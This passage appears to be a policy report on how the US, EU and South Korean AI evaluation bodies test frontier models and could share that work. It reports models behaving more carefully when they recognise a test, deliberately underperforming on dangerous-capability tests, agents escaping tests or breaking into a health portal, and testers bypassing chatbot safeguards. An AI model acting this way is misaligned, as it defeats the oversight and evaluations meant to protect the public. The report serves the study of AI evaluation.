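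The first of these, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026 the centre tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier.

According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. It nearly matched the leaders only in mathematics.

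CAISI also concluded that the gap between American and Chinese models was growing. The Decoder objected that an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly constant gap, and suspected that CAISI had a political agenda. The two measures use different tests, so the disagreement doesn't show that CAISI's measurements are wrong. But the administration wants CAISI to help American companies win abroad, so the centre should expect this suspicion. Publishing equally detailed results for American models would help to answer it.

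The most detailed recent results are in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI wrote with the British institute. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes two tests. One gave models 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far they got towards a working attack. The other simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

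| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading U.S. models | GLM-5.2, another Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser flaws | 32.2% | 76.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws that led to full control of the target | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards for the tests, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not block the attacks. A user in July might therefore have got more help with hacking from Kimi K3 than from the public versions of the stronger American models. Comparing capability alone would not have shown this.

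According to Hindustan Times, the White House told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. The Kimi K3 report came out about six weeks later, so officials evidently made at least one exception. The centre's work on American models still reaches the public mostly through the developers. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes arrangements in which the company either reviews and possibly redacts outside evaluators' work before they may publish it, or summarises the findings itself.

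Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by the British institute but none discovered by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention. CAISI also appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, but Transformer concluded that the results had little influence on the decision.

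The Korean AISI has done more testing in Korea than abroad. Kim listed its safety evaluations for the government's project to develop Korean general-purpose models, and its assessments of AI for Kakao and the National Assembly before they used it. The institute tests models in Korean because a model's safety results can differ between Korean and English.

In October, 정 saw staff demonstrate the institute's evaluation platform, which they use to test Korean and foreign models for cybersecurity and national security risks and for agents acting on their own. On 12 November the institute and the ministry also launched a group of 80 volunteers from the public who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks the reports and shares them with the companies concerned. This is a cheap way to learn about problems testers might not think of, but volunteers won't find out whether a model can design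 a weapon.

The AI Office had published no test results by early December.

### What a test can miss

#### A short testing window

Thirty days may be plenty of time to show that a model is unsafe. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, bypassed the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. It needed less than 12 hours of testing for each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. Showing that a model is safe takes much longer, because the reviewer has to look for failures that may be rare.

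Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. A reviewer who runs it 500 times has a 39% chance of seeing this. For a 95% chance, the reviewer needs almost 3,000 runs. If each run takes five hours, finishing in 30 days requires about 21 copies of the model working day and night. Extra computing power can therefore make up for a short review period, but only if the reviewer already knows what to test. If millions of people use the model after release, a one-in-1,000 failure would happen many times a day.

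Small samples also make it hard to measure how capable a model is. Kimi K3's one success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. The GAO conceded that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use its results to rank the four chatbots.

#### Models that recognise a test

Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI safety tests. A model can infer that it is probably in a test from clues such as a fictional company with a bland name or a password file left in an obvious place. Some models have remarked on this in their written reasoning. If a model then behaves more carefully than it would with real users, the review will overstate how well it behaves in public use. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, and the reviewer might conclude that it lacks them.

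Reviewers can make tests more realistic and read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but that reasoning may leave out things that affect its answer. With access to the model's internal workings, they can look for the pattern of activity that goes with recognising a test, suppress it and see whether the behaviour changes. The Commission can demand this access, which reviewers who can only send the model questions don't have.

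A model may also make the opposite mistake and attack a real network because it treats the network as a simulation in which nobody can get hurt.

#### Tests that models outgrow

By December 2026, Britain's institute had spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest cyberattack test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help. The network had no human defenders, and the institute tested the models without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could do the same with the released version.

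Five months earlier, the 32-step network attack in the Kimi K3 assessment was still a demanding test. Four publicly available closed models had completed it, and the best succeeded six or seven times out of ten.

When a model completes a test, the reviewer learns only the minimum level of its abilities. The institute therefore called its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling". Zero Energy can still help the institute compare models from other companies, which it plans to test. But a reviewer who has 30 days with a model cannot use a new test that takes five months to build, so the harder test has to be ready before the model arrives.

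Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described biology tests had also quickly stopped distinguishing between models, including all the tests meant to capture practical laboratory skills. So little is published about most other biology tests that outsiders cannot tell what they measure. If the tasks in the classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 don't get harder every few months, nearly every new frontier model will pass the threshold, and officials will no longer be able to use the benchmark to identify which models to worry about most.

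### Do developers act on the findings?

The broadest evidence is from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They extracted 1,120 findings and used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide which were hazards. They found that 211 pointed to a credible safety hazard in an identifiable model or developer, and 179 of those met the study's criteria for significant risk.

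For each of these 179 cases, the researchers looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding. They found no such response in 154 cases, or 86%. A government policy response followed in 40 of the 211 cases, or 19%, and only one of those involved binding action.

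The 86% is best read as an upper limit on the share of warnings that developers ignored. A company may fix a weakness without announcing it, or announce a fix without saying who found the problem. The study also can't count confidential findings, and developers can probably change a model most easily during confidential testing before release. The result is still bad, because neither the public nor most governments can tell whether a company fixed a problem quietly or didn't fix it.

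The GAO's tests had the same problem. All four companies described stronger safeguards in their replies. OpenAI went furthest, rerunning the requests behind 325 of the responses on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer answers. But no independent party verified the results, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. The companies might have strengthened their safeguards without the GAO, since they release new models every few months.

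A second test would show whether a developer had fixed the problems found in the first. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators working inside a developer could set a period for fixes and then check that they were made. If CAISI reported even the number of weaknesses it found and the number that remained on a second test, outsiders would know much more about whether problems get fixed.

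### Private auditors and government clearances

Private evaluators can pay more and specialise more narrowly than governments, and they may get more time. METR ran risk-assessment exercises from February to March and from August to October 2026. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR confidential information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, could not publish freely in the second half of 2026, so METR, a non-profit, was more independent in this respect.

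But not all private evaluators get such terms. Some agreements let a developer back out and keep damaging findings private, so the public learns only that a review took place. Even METR's report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked independent audits, measurable thresholds and clear rules about who decides.

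Better reporting rules would help. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a public body designate and oversee private auditors. The developer and this body would both get the full findings, and the public would get a statement of what the auditor examined, the overall result and its limitations. Under the White House Accord, the auditor reports only to the developer's directors.

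The main argument for government testers is that governments hold relevant secrets, and not only about nuclear weapons. Knowing where a country's defences are weak, for example, helps testers judge whether a model could defeat them. Developers also have secrets to protect, and Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, warned in 2025 that tighter security would make access even harder for outside evaluators. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), which Google supported, proposes ways to provide that access safely.

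This case is strong for weapons and the most sensitive parts of cybersecurity, but it doesn't require every tester to be an official. Governments can give private employees security clearances. Private contractors operate the Energy Department's weapons laboratories, for example. But a private auditor can't clear its own staff or decide which secrets they see.

Governments could sensibly leave classified questions to officials and contractors with security clearances and give most of the rest to private specialists, who would report their full findings to a public authority. All three governments would still need enough skilled staff of their own to recognize poor work by private auditors. With $10 million a year, CAISI would struggle to check the auditors of six large companies while also testing the companies' models.

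## How the three already work together, and what gets in the way

The three reviewers are short of money, staff or access, so they have an obvious reason to share the work, and they already share some of it. CAISI, the AI Office and the Korean AISI belong to the same international network, which has published three joint tests, and their governments have made looser agreements in pairs. These arrangements mostly help the three compare methods. None requires anyone to share a model or a result, or to accept another government's findings. Access to the newest models is harder to share, because American companies make most of them and the White House wants a say in which foreigners get them.

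### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments agreed to create at the Seoul summit, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its founding mission statement sets out only intentions, so members are not obliged to share anything. They "intend" to concentrate on areas such as research and testing, and they plan to share the most relevant research results "as appropriate".

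According to the UK government, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. The network's new name probably made little difference to its work, which had been about measurement from the start.

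### Three joint tests

In the first test, a rehearsal in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on the same public sets of questions. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their results differed. On a set of school maths problems, Singapore scored the model at 89.9% and the Americans at 96.4%. The teams swapped code and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to differences in how each program picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much the model could write while reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

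The second gap came from how the teams tested the model, not from a bug. On a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the British one. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. If a law had set a threshold of 80, the same model would have been above it in the American test and below it in the other two. The American approach is better for a safety review, since a criminal will also work to get the most out of a model. But it means that a score depends on the tester's effort as well as on the model.

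In February 2025, Singapore led the second exercise, which tested safeguards in ten languages on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that members translated more than 6,000 prompts. Some were requests for help with crimes or with invading someone's privacy, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. On average, human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. In Korean, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the trick prompts.

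The institutes also checked whether a third AI model could mark the answers. It disagreed with the human reviewers on 6.7% of the Korean answers and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. In many of these cases, the tested model had opened with a warning but then given the harmful information, and the AI marker accepted the answer because of the warning.

Translation also caused problems. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there. The right answer to a shared question can therefore differ between countries, and this is likely to be a bigger problem for questions about fraud, privacy and copyright than for questions about nerve agents.

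The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and tested agents. Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each language. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, averaged across languages, one agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%. These rates reflect both unsafe behavior and incompetence, because an agent could also fail some of the harmless tasks by being unable to use the tools. In English, agents failed to execute about 30% of the harmless tasks.

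The AI markers did worse here than on conversations. They disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the marker and the language. In one task, a user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the AI markers classed the request as harmless.

Britain led the other part, on hacking, and ran the tests with Australia and the AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the AI Office as one of only three members to do so. Doubling the amount of text that an agent could process, from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reports that agents had run into faults in the test environment on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. A reviewer who doesn't look for such faults may conclude that a model can't hack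 when the test was partly broken.

The United States took no part in the third exercise. But the AI Office ran the hacking tests using a version of the public benchmark Cybench that the US government's CAISI had written and posted online.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, recorded what each member did in all three exercises. For the three governments, the published record looks like this:

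| Exercise | United States | EU AI Office | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024: maths, reading and languages | Co-led and ran tests | No documented role | No documented role |
| February 2025: safeguards in ten languages, and hacking | Comments on the hacking analysis | Comments and discussion | Translated, marked and analysed answers in Korean |
| July 2025: agents | Did not take part | Ran hacking tests | Ran its own variations of the fraud and leak tests |

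The AI Office and the Korean AISI took on more with each exercise, while the American role shrank. Korea's variations in 2025 compared models of different sizes, and the larger ones were generally safer, with one unexplained exception. But the three have never run the same test on the same model in a published exercise. Adan and colleagues had found no fourth exercise by October 2026.

In the joint testing exercises, the lead institutes ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results, while others often translated and marked. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs. An institute that hasn't run the models learns a good deal about testing but may be unable to repeat the test at home. South Korea has partly moved past this stage, at least for models whose weights it can download.

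Some joint testing continued after the American absence in 2025. CAISI and the British institute assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The model's weights were public, so neither government had to ask for access or worry about an American firm's secrets.

In 2026, members of the network met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference and completed their first best-practice document. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, recording settings, scoring answers and getting the best performance out of a model, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The 2024 scores differed because testers handled these things differently. The advice is voluntary, but if all three governments followed it, an official in Brussels could at least tell why a score from Seoul was lower.

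### Agreements in pairs

#### The United States and South Korea

The United States and South Korea signed a Technology Prosperity Deal on 29 October 2025 (IANS's *S. Korea, US sign cooperation deal on AI, space, mobile networks*). It is a memorandum of understanding that covers AI, quantum computing, mobile networks and space. Its AI provisions include pro-innovation policies, exports of trusted technology, safety standards and protection of computing hardware, according to Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI would work with the Korean AISI to align global standards.

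The memorandum doesn't bind either side, and the news site Hoodline (2025) reported that either can end it by written notice. The two countries also have an older, formal agreement on scientific cooperation, which they extended for ten years in 2023, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). That agreement is more durable, but it covers research in general. In February 2026 the governments agreed to set up a working group to carry out the memorandum (MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026)). AI is one of at least seven subjects on its list.

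Aligning standards is worthwhile, especially while South Korea is still writing its rules for frontier models. But an agreement on how to measure a model's hacking ability gives the Korean AISI no right to access the model. Four months after the working group was announced, the Commerce Department treated South Koreans like any other foreigners in its letter to Anthropic.

#### The European Union and South Korea

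The EU and South Korea have had a Digital Partnership since November 2022. Ministers and commissioners meet under it to discuss chips, networks, cybersecurity, data and AI. It is a political commitment without legal force, and on AI it mostly commits the two sides to keep each other informed and to cooperate in international bodies. In March 2025 they concluded negotiations on a separate digital trade agreement, which is a treaty but covers data flows and electronic commerce.

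Of the three pairs, the EU and South Korea have the most to gain from working together more closely, because each has a binding law with duties for frontier models, and many of the same American companies will have to report to both. The Korean AISI's guide to the EU's Code of Practice is a modest, practical step that South Korea could take without any agreement.

#### The AI Office and CAISI

In April 2024, CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the AI Office made a non-binding agreement to hold a regular dialogue on matters such as benchmarks and emerging risks. They did so through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, a forum created under President Biden that appears to have lapsed since Trump's return. Since then their visible contact has been through the network, including the borrowed Cybench code. Cooperation between them is also difficult because a company that shows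 CAISI a model voluntarily may be much less willing to do so if it thinks the results will reach the AI Office, which can fine it.

### Washington asks to go first

On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the U.S. government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 in June.

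A senior US official said the White House wanted to review the models and make sure that American systems were secure before partners got them. The official added that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*).

A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, but the government played it down in public, saying the institute was still working closely with Washington and both companies and that no country could tackle the risks alone, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came at a bad time for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who was in New York that week proposing a leading role for the institute and a single set of global principles for AI. Trump called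 worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme".

Anthropic had already kept its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from the institute. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, and that it was working with the U.S. government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible (enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*). The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed to a parliamentary committee that it had no access to Mythos 5.1, and said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

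The official's claim about "every new frontier model" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that it had spent the weeks before the launch of Fable 5 testing its safeguards with both governments. South Korean broadcaster SBS called the request a departure from usual practice. The two accounts can both be true if the Americans had already been testing models first without outsiders noticing. The British institute had also tested GPT-6.2 Astra by December, so the request did not exclude it permanently.

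A tester that goes second still has less time. In the earlier example, a fictional company gives its model to security companies on 2 August and to the public on 1 September. If the U.S. government uses its full 30 days before the August release, the British testers start on 2 August and have a month before the public gets the model. If the company instead releases the model to everyone at the same time, the British testers have no time with it before the public does.

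Washington reasonably argues that a country may want to patch the networks a model could attack before the model is shared abroad. There was a recent example of the danger. Australia disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). But making the better-funded British institute wait also delays news of flaws that American officials would want to fix.

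For the EU and South Korea, the precedent matters more than the case itself. The official spoke of "partners", which could include South Korea as well as Britain. The Korean AISI has an agreement with OpenAI but cannot enforce it. The European Commission can demand a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. A White House request would be no defence against such a demand, so the company would have to choose which of the two to refuse. An export-control letter would put the company in a worse position. The June letter applied to any foreign person anywhere, so unless Washington granted a licence, a developer could have broken American law by giving the model to the Commission's evaluators and European law by refusing. The only reason this conflict did not arise in June is that the Commission's powers began on 2 August.

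### South Korea's access to Mythos

On 3 June 2026, South Korea's science ministry announced that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which handles cyberattacks on civilian networks, would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. The access came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix security flaws. *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, cites the Financial Times on a wider expansion to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom.

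The arrangement was useful, but KISA took part as a user. The programme let it search for security holes in Korean systems, while the Korean AISI is responsible for judging whether the model itself is safe. KISA's access also depended on Anthropic, which in turn depended on the U.S. government.

Nine days later, the Commerce Department's letter took Mythos 5 offline. KISA may have lost little, since its access predated Mythos 5 and the company kept older models running. But allied governments had now seen that the US government could cut off a defensive tool overnight with a single letter.

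South Korea reacted within weeks. On 16 July, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon announced that the country would build its own AI model for cybersecurity by the end of the year. *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park Chan-kyong, 2026) links the plan directly to the American clampdown. On 20 July, Bae said governments would probably tighten their control over frontier models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons" (Lee, 2026, *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*).

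Under the plan, the ministry would train existing Korean models further on security data and use the result first in the public sector. That is modest compared with building a model of Mythos's class, which Bae estimated would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, at a hardware cost of roughly 3.5 trillion won ($2.37 billion). Korean developers were each getting government support equivalent to 500 to 735 chips, so such a model would need about 14 to 20 times as many, even before allowing for differences between chips. Bae was still trying to persuade the finance officials.

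South Korea could use a home-grown model without the risk of anyone abroad switching it off, and the Korean AISI could examine it without asking a foreign company. But a home-grown model would not improve the institute's access to the American models that Koreans use.

### Trade pressure

The Trump administration treats many foreign rules on technology as unfair barriers to American companies. In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines, taxes and regulations aimed at those companies. That spring, the U.S. mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In a joint statement on trade in August 2025, the EU and the United States committed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In November, Lutnick said in Brussels that better terms for European steel and aluminium depended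 on changes to the EU's digital rules. A month later, the U.S. trade representative threatened to restrict European service companies and named the French AI developer Mistral as one of them.

Most of these complaints concerned the EU's laws on online platforms and digital taxes, and the Commission has always maintained that its laws are not up for negotiation. Its handling of frontier models has so far been consistent with that position. The Omnibus left those rules alone, and the AI Office sent its first requests within a month of getting its powers. But pressure could have a less visible effect by making officials slower to open a case or readier to settle one. If the Commission does open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it will be investigating two of the most prominent American AI companies while the US can still threaten tariffs. If officials acted cautiously, outsiders would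 find it very hard to tell whether the reason was the evidence or concern about steel tariffs.

South Korea is more exposed, because it relies on the United States for defence as well as trade. The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) commits the two countries to address non-tariff barriers, which are rules other than import duties that make trade harder. The first item is about cars, but the minister who decides when to end the grace period for the AI Basic Act will know that a safety duty that falls almost entirely on American developers is easy to describe as such a barrier.

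### Classified tests and confidential data

Officials can't share some information with other governments even when they want to. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is classified, so the AI Office and the Korean ministry don't know which tasks it contains or what score makes a model "covered". Each may be judging the same model's hacking ability without knowing how its own test compares with the American one.

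The United States has agreements with the EU and South Korea on protecting each other's classified information. They set rules for how the recipient must store and handle the information, but don't require either side to share it.

Even some of the institutes most committed to openness defend keeping parts of their tests secret. At the time of the 2026 Seoul meeting, the Canadian institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive items such as cyber datasets, weapons questions and successful jailbreaks. This is sensible, and CAISI's practice roughly fits it, since it published the Cybench code. But the withheld material is what another government would most need in order to trust the result.

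All three governments legally protect developers' secrets. In the United States, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. South Korean officials have a general duty to keep what they learn at work confidential. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to protect confidential information, and allows it to exchange such information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

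That wording suits MSIT, a regulator, far better than CAISI. A lawyer for a developer could argue that the clause doesn't allow the Commission to send CAISI anything confidential, however good the arrangement between them. The same question would arise for the Korean AISI, since it isn't a regulator either.

A developer can remove most of these limits by consenting. OpenAI has agreements with CAISI and the Korean AISI and has to answer the AI Office's questions, so it could let all three read the same test report. But the Commission could use a damaging report as evidence for a fine, and the Commerce Department could use it as grounds for another letter, so the company has good reason to give each agency only what it is required to.

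## What further cooperation could achieve

The three governments could warn each other about incidents and use the same test methods without new laws. They could also share some test results if the developer agrees. Two more ambitious steps would need legislation, at least in the United States: mutual recognition, in which one government accepts another's findings instead of repeating the review, and common limits that bind developers everywhere.

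### Warning each other about incidents

In November, Henna Virkkunen said that the European Commission had learned from the press of some break-ins by AI agents. Under a warning arrangement, a government that received a serious report would tell the other two within a day or so which model had caused the incident, what it had done and what traces it had left. A hospital in Busan or Lyon could then search its logs for those traces while the agents were still active.

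Cybersecurity agencies, including CISA in the United States and KISA in South Korea, have long exchanged warnings like this about software flaws and human hackers. They could include warnings about AI agents without a new law, as long as the warnings contained no company secrets. They would be less likely to hear of incidents that involved no hacking, such as a model that hid a dangerous ability from its testers, so the safety institutes would have to pass those on.

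The United States would gain the most from sharing incident reports, because no federal law makes developers report incidents. The EU already requires such reports, and South Korea is about to. If an American company's agents attacked a Korean bank, officials in Seoul might get a formal report before anyone in Washington did. The federal government would have less to offer in return. California collects incident reports under SB 53 and may send them to federal agencies, but the law does not mention foreign governments.

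Developers might well object to governments sharing their reports, because a report that a company had to make to the South Korean government could end up at the US Commerce Department, which could respond with another export-control letter. The EU has a similar problem. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information only with foreign regulators, and the American regulator with the most obvious power over frontier models is the bureau responsible for export controls.

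The three would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. The Paris Declaration, which nine governments and several developers had signed by 10 November 2026, is a first step. Its signatories see value in aligning their definitions and in sharing "material precursor signals of serious harm" (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). These signals would include near misses, such as an agent that escapes from a test and hurts nobody. Britain, France and Japan were listed as signatories, but the United States, South Korea and the European Commission were not.

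### Sharing test methods

If all three governments tested models in the same way, an official in Seoul could read an American score and know roughly what the Korean AISI would have found. No law prevents them from doing so. The AI Office has already used CAISI's code, and the AI Basic Act lists international cooperation among the Korean AISI's tasks.

Cooperation is difficult because the institutes keep their most useful tests secret. Exam boards deal with a similar problem by writing different questions to the same specification. The institutes could agree on the kind of computer network to simulate, the time allowed and the scoring, and then each build its own tasks in private. To check that the tests were equally hard, each institute would run its own on the same two open-weight models, one strong and one weak. If the strong model completed 60% of the tasks in Washington and 35% in Seoul,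 the Korean tasks might be harder or the Korean testers less practised. The two teams could look for the cause by comparing their procedures, without showing each other the tasks.

The three institutes would have to keep building new tests as models outgrew the old ones. If each test took five months to build, as Britain's Zero Energy did, the institutes could stagger their work and have a new one about every seven weeks, but only if they trusted each other enough to share them.

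The AI Office and the Korean AISI would get methods that they lack the staff to develop alone. The United States would gain influence over foreign rules. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed CAISI in 2025, he told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A Korean rule that relies on a test CAISI helped to write is less likely to surprise an American company. The EU and South Korea would risk ending up with methods that reflect American priorities. For example, the EU's Code of Practice covers harmful manipulation of people, which the US government has shown much less interest in testing for.

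### Sharing test results

Suppose CAISI finds that a model without its safeguards completes a simulated network attack nine times out of ten. The AI Office could use that result to decide which model to evaluate first. South Korea's MSIT might find it even more useful, because the country's safety duties apply only to models that pose a risk of widespread harm, and the ministry has few ways to measure that risk itself.

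Governments can freely share results on open-weight models. For other models, trade-secret laws limit sharing unless the developer waives their protection. Companies that need both American and European clearance for a merger usually sign waivers that let the authorities discuss confidential documents, because contradictory decisions could ruin the deal. An AI developer has less reason to sign one, since it can release its model without anyone's approval.

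The Commission could make signing less risky by promising to treat a shared result only as a reason to start its own evaluation, and never as evidence for a fine. It would lose little by doing so, because its evaluators can demand full access to the model and repeat the test.

The United States would give up some control over sensitive information by sharing test results with allies. The White House wants to test new American models before allies do, so it is unlikely to send Brussels a list of weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. Security researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software commonly give the maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. A similar delay would also suit the sharing of test results, although a government that learned of a dangerous flaw three months late might wonder whether it had missed others.

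The Paris signatories took an easier route by agreeing to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This avoids most of the legal problems but leaves out the most alarming results.

### Accepting each other's reports

The argument for mutual recognition has four steps:

1. The three governments review the same models.
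2. They can make their tests comparable.
3. Repeating a review wastes evaluators, who are scarce.
4. So once one government has reviewed a model, the others should accept its report.

American companies sell the same few models in all three places, so the governments mostly review the same ones. But their rules differ in scope, so one government may review a model that the others' rules leave out. Even when all three cover a model, the version may differ from place to place. CAISI might test a version without safeguards in July, the company might retrain it in August, and Koreans might use it in September with filters that U.S. reviewers had not tested in Korean.

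A report would therefore have to identify the exact version of the model. For the weights, the developer could supply a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one number in the file changes the code. The filters and instructions around the model would need a separate record.

The institutes could make many of their tests comparable, but other governments would have to take the result of the classified American hacking benchmark on trust. Even with comparable scores, the United States, the European Union and South Korea could reach different verdicts on the same model, because they have never agreed how good at hacking a model can be before it needs restrictions.

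Evaluators are scarce, but by early December 2026 cooperation could have saved them very little duplicated work, since the AI Office had not yet announced any tests. Some repetition is also useful. If each team has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw, there is a 94% chance that at least one of three teams working independently will find it. If all three follow the same method, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance falls back towards 60%.

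Even if the governments solved these problems, they would still need reviews for different purposes. CAISI measures what a model can do. The Commission has to decide whether a developer has broken the AI Act, which also depends on how the developer manages risks, protects its weights and reports incidents. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must let the developer see the evidence, which it couldn't do with a classified American report.

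A government can act on another government's finding of danger more easily than on its finding of safety. If CAISI reports that a model can help someone build a biological weapon, the Commission can open its own evaluation straight away, but if CAISI reports that it found nothing, the Commission still has to ask how thoroughly CAISI tested the model.

#### Aircraft certification

A new type of airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before American airlines can fly it, and one from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, before European airlines can. An agreement between the United States and the EU, signed in June 2008 and in force since May 2011, divides the work. The manufacturer's home agency does the main review. The other agency still issues its own certificate, but concentrates on new technology and on points where the two sets of rules differ. It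 accepts many small changes and simple parts without further review.

The two sides had long prepared for this. The FAA had made agreements with individual European countries decades earlier, and in the 1980s and 1990s officials worked to bring American and European design rules closer together. The EU then created EASA, which began work in 2003. Both agencies already had the power to ground unsafe aircraft.

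Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. EASA suspended flights a day before the FAA did, and carried out its own review before allowing the aircraft back into service in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA. The aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States survived because it let EASA make its own checks and EASA had the engineers to do so. If the EU's AI Office relied on foreign reports for ten years, it might no longer have staff who could make such checks.

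#### Medicine factories

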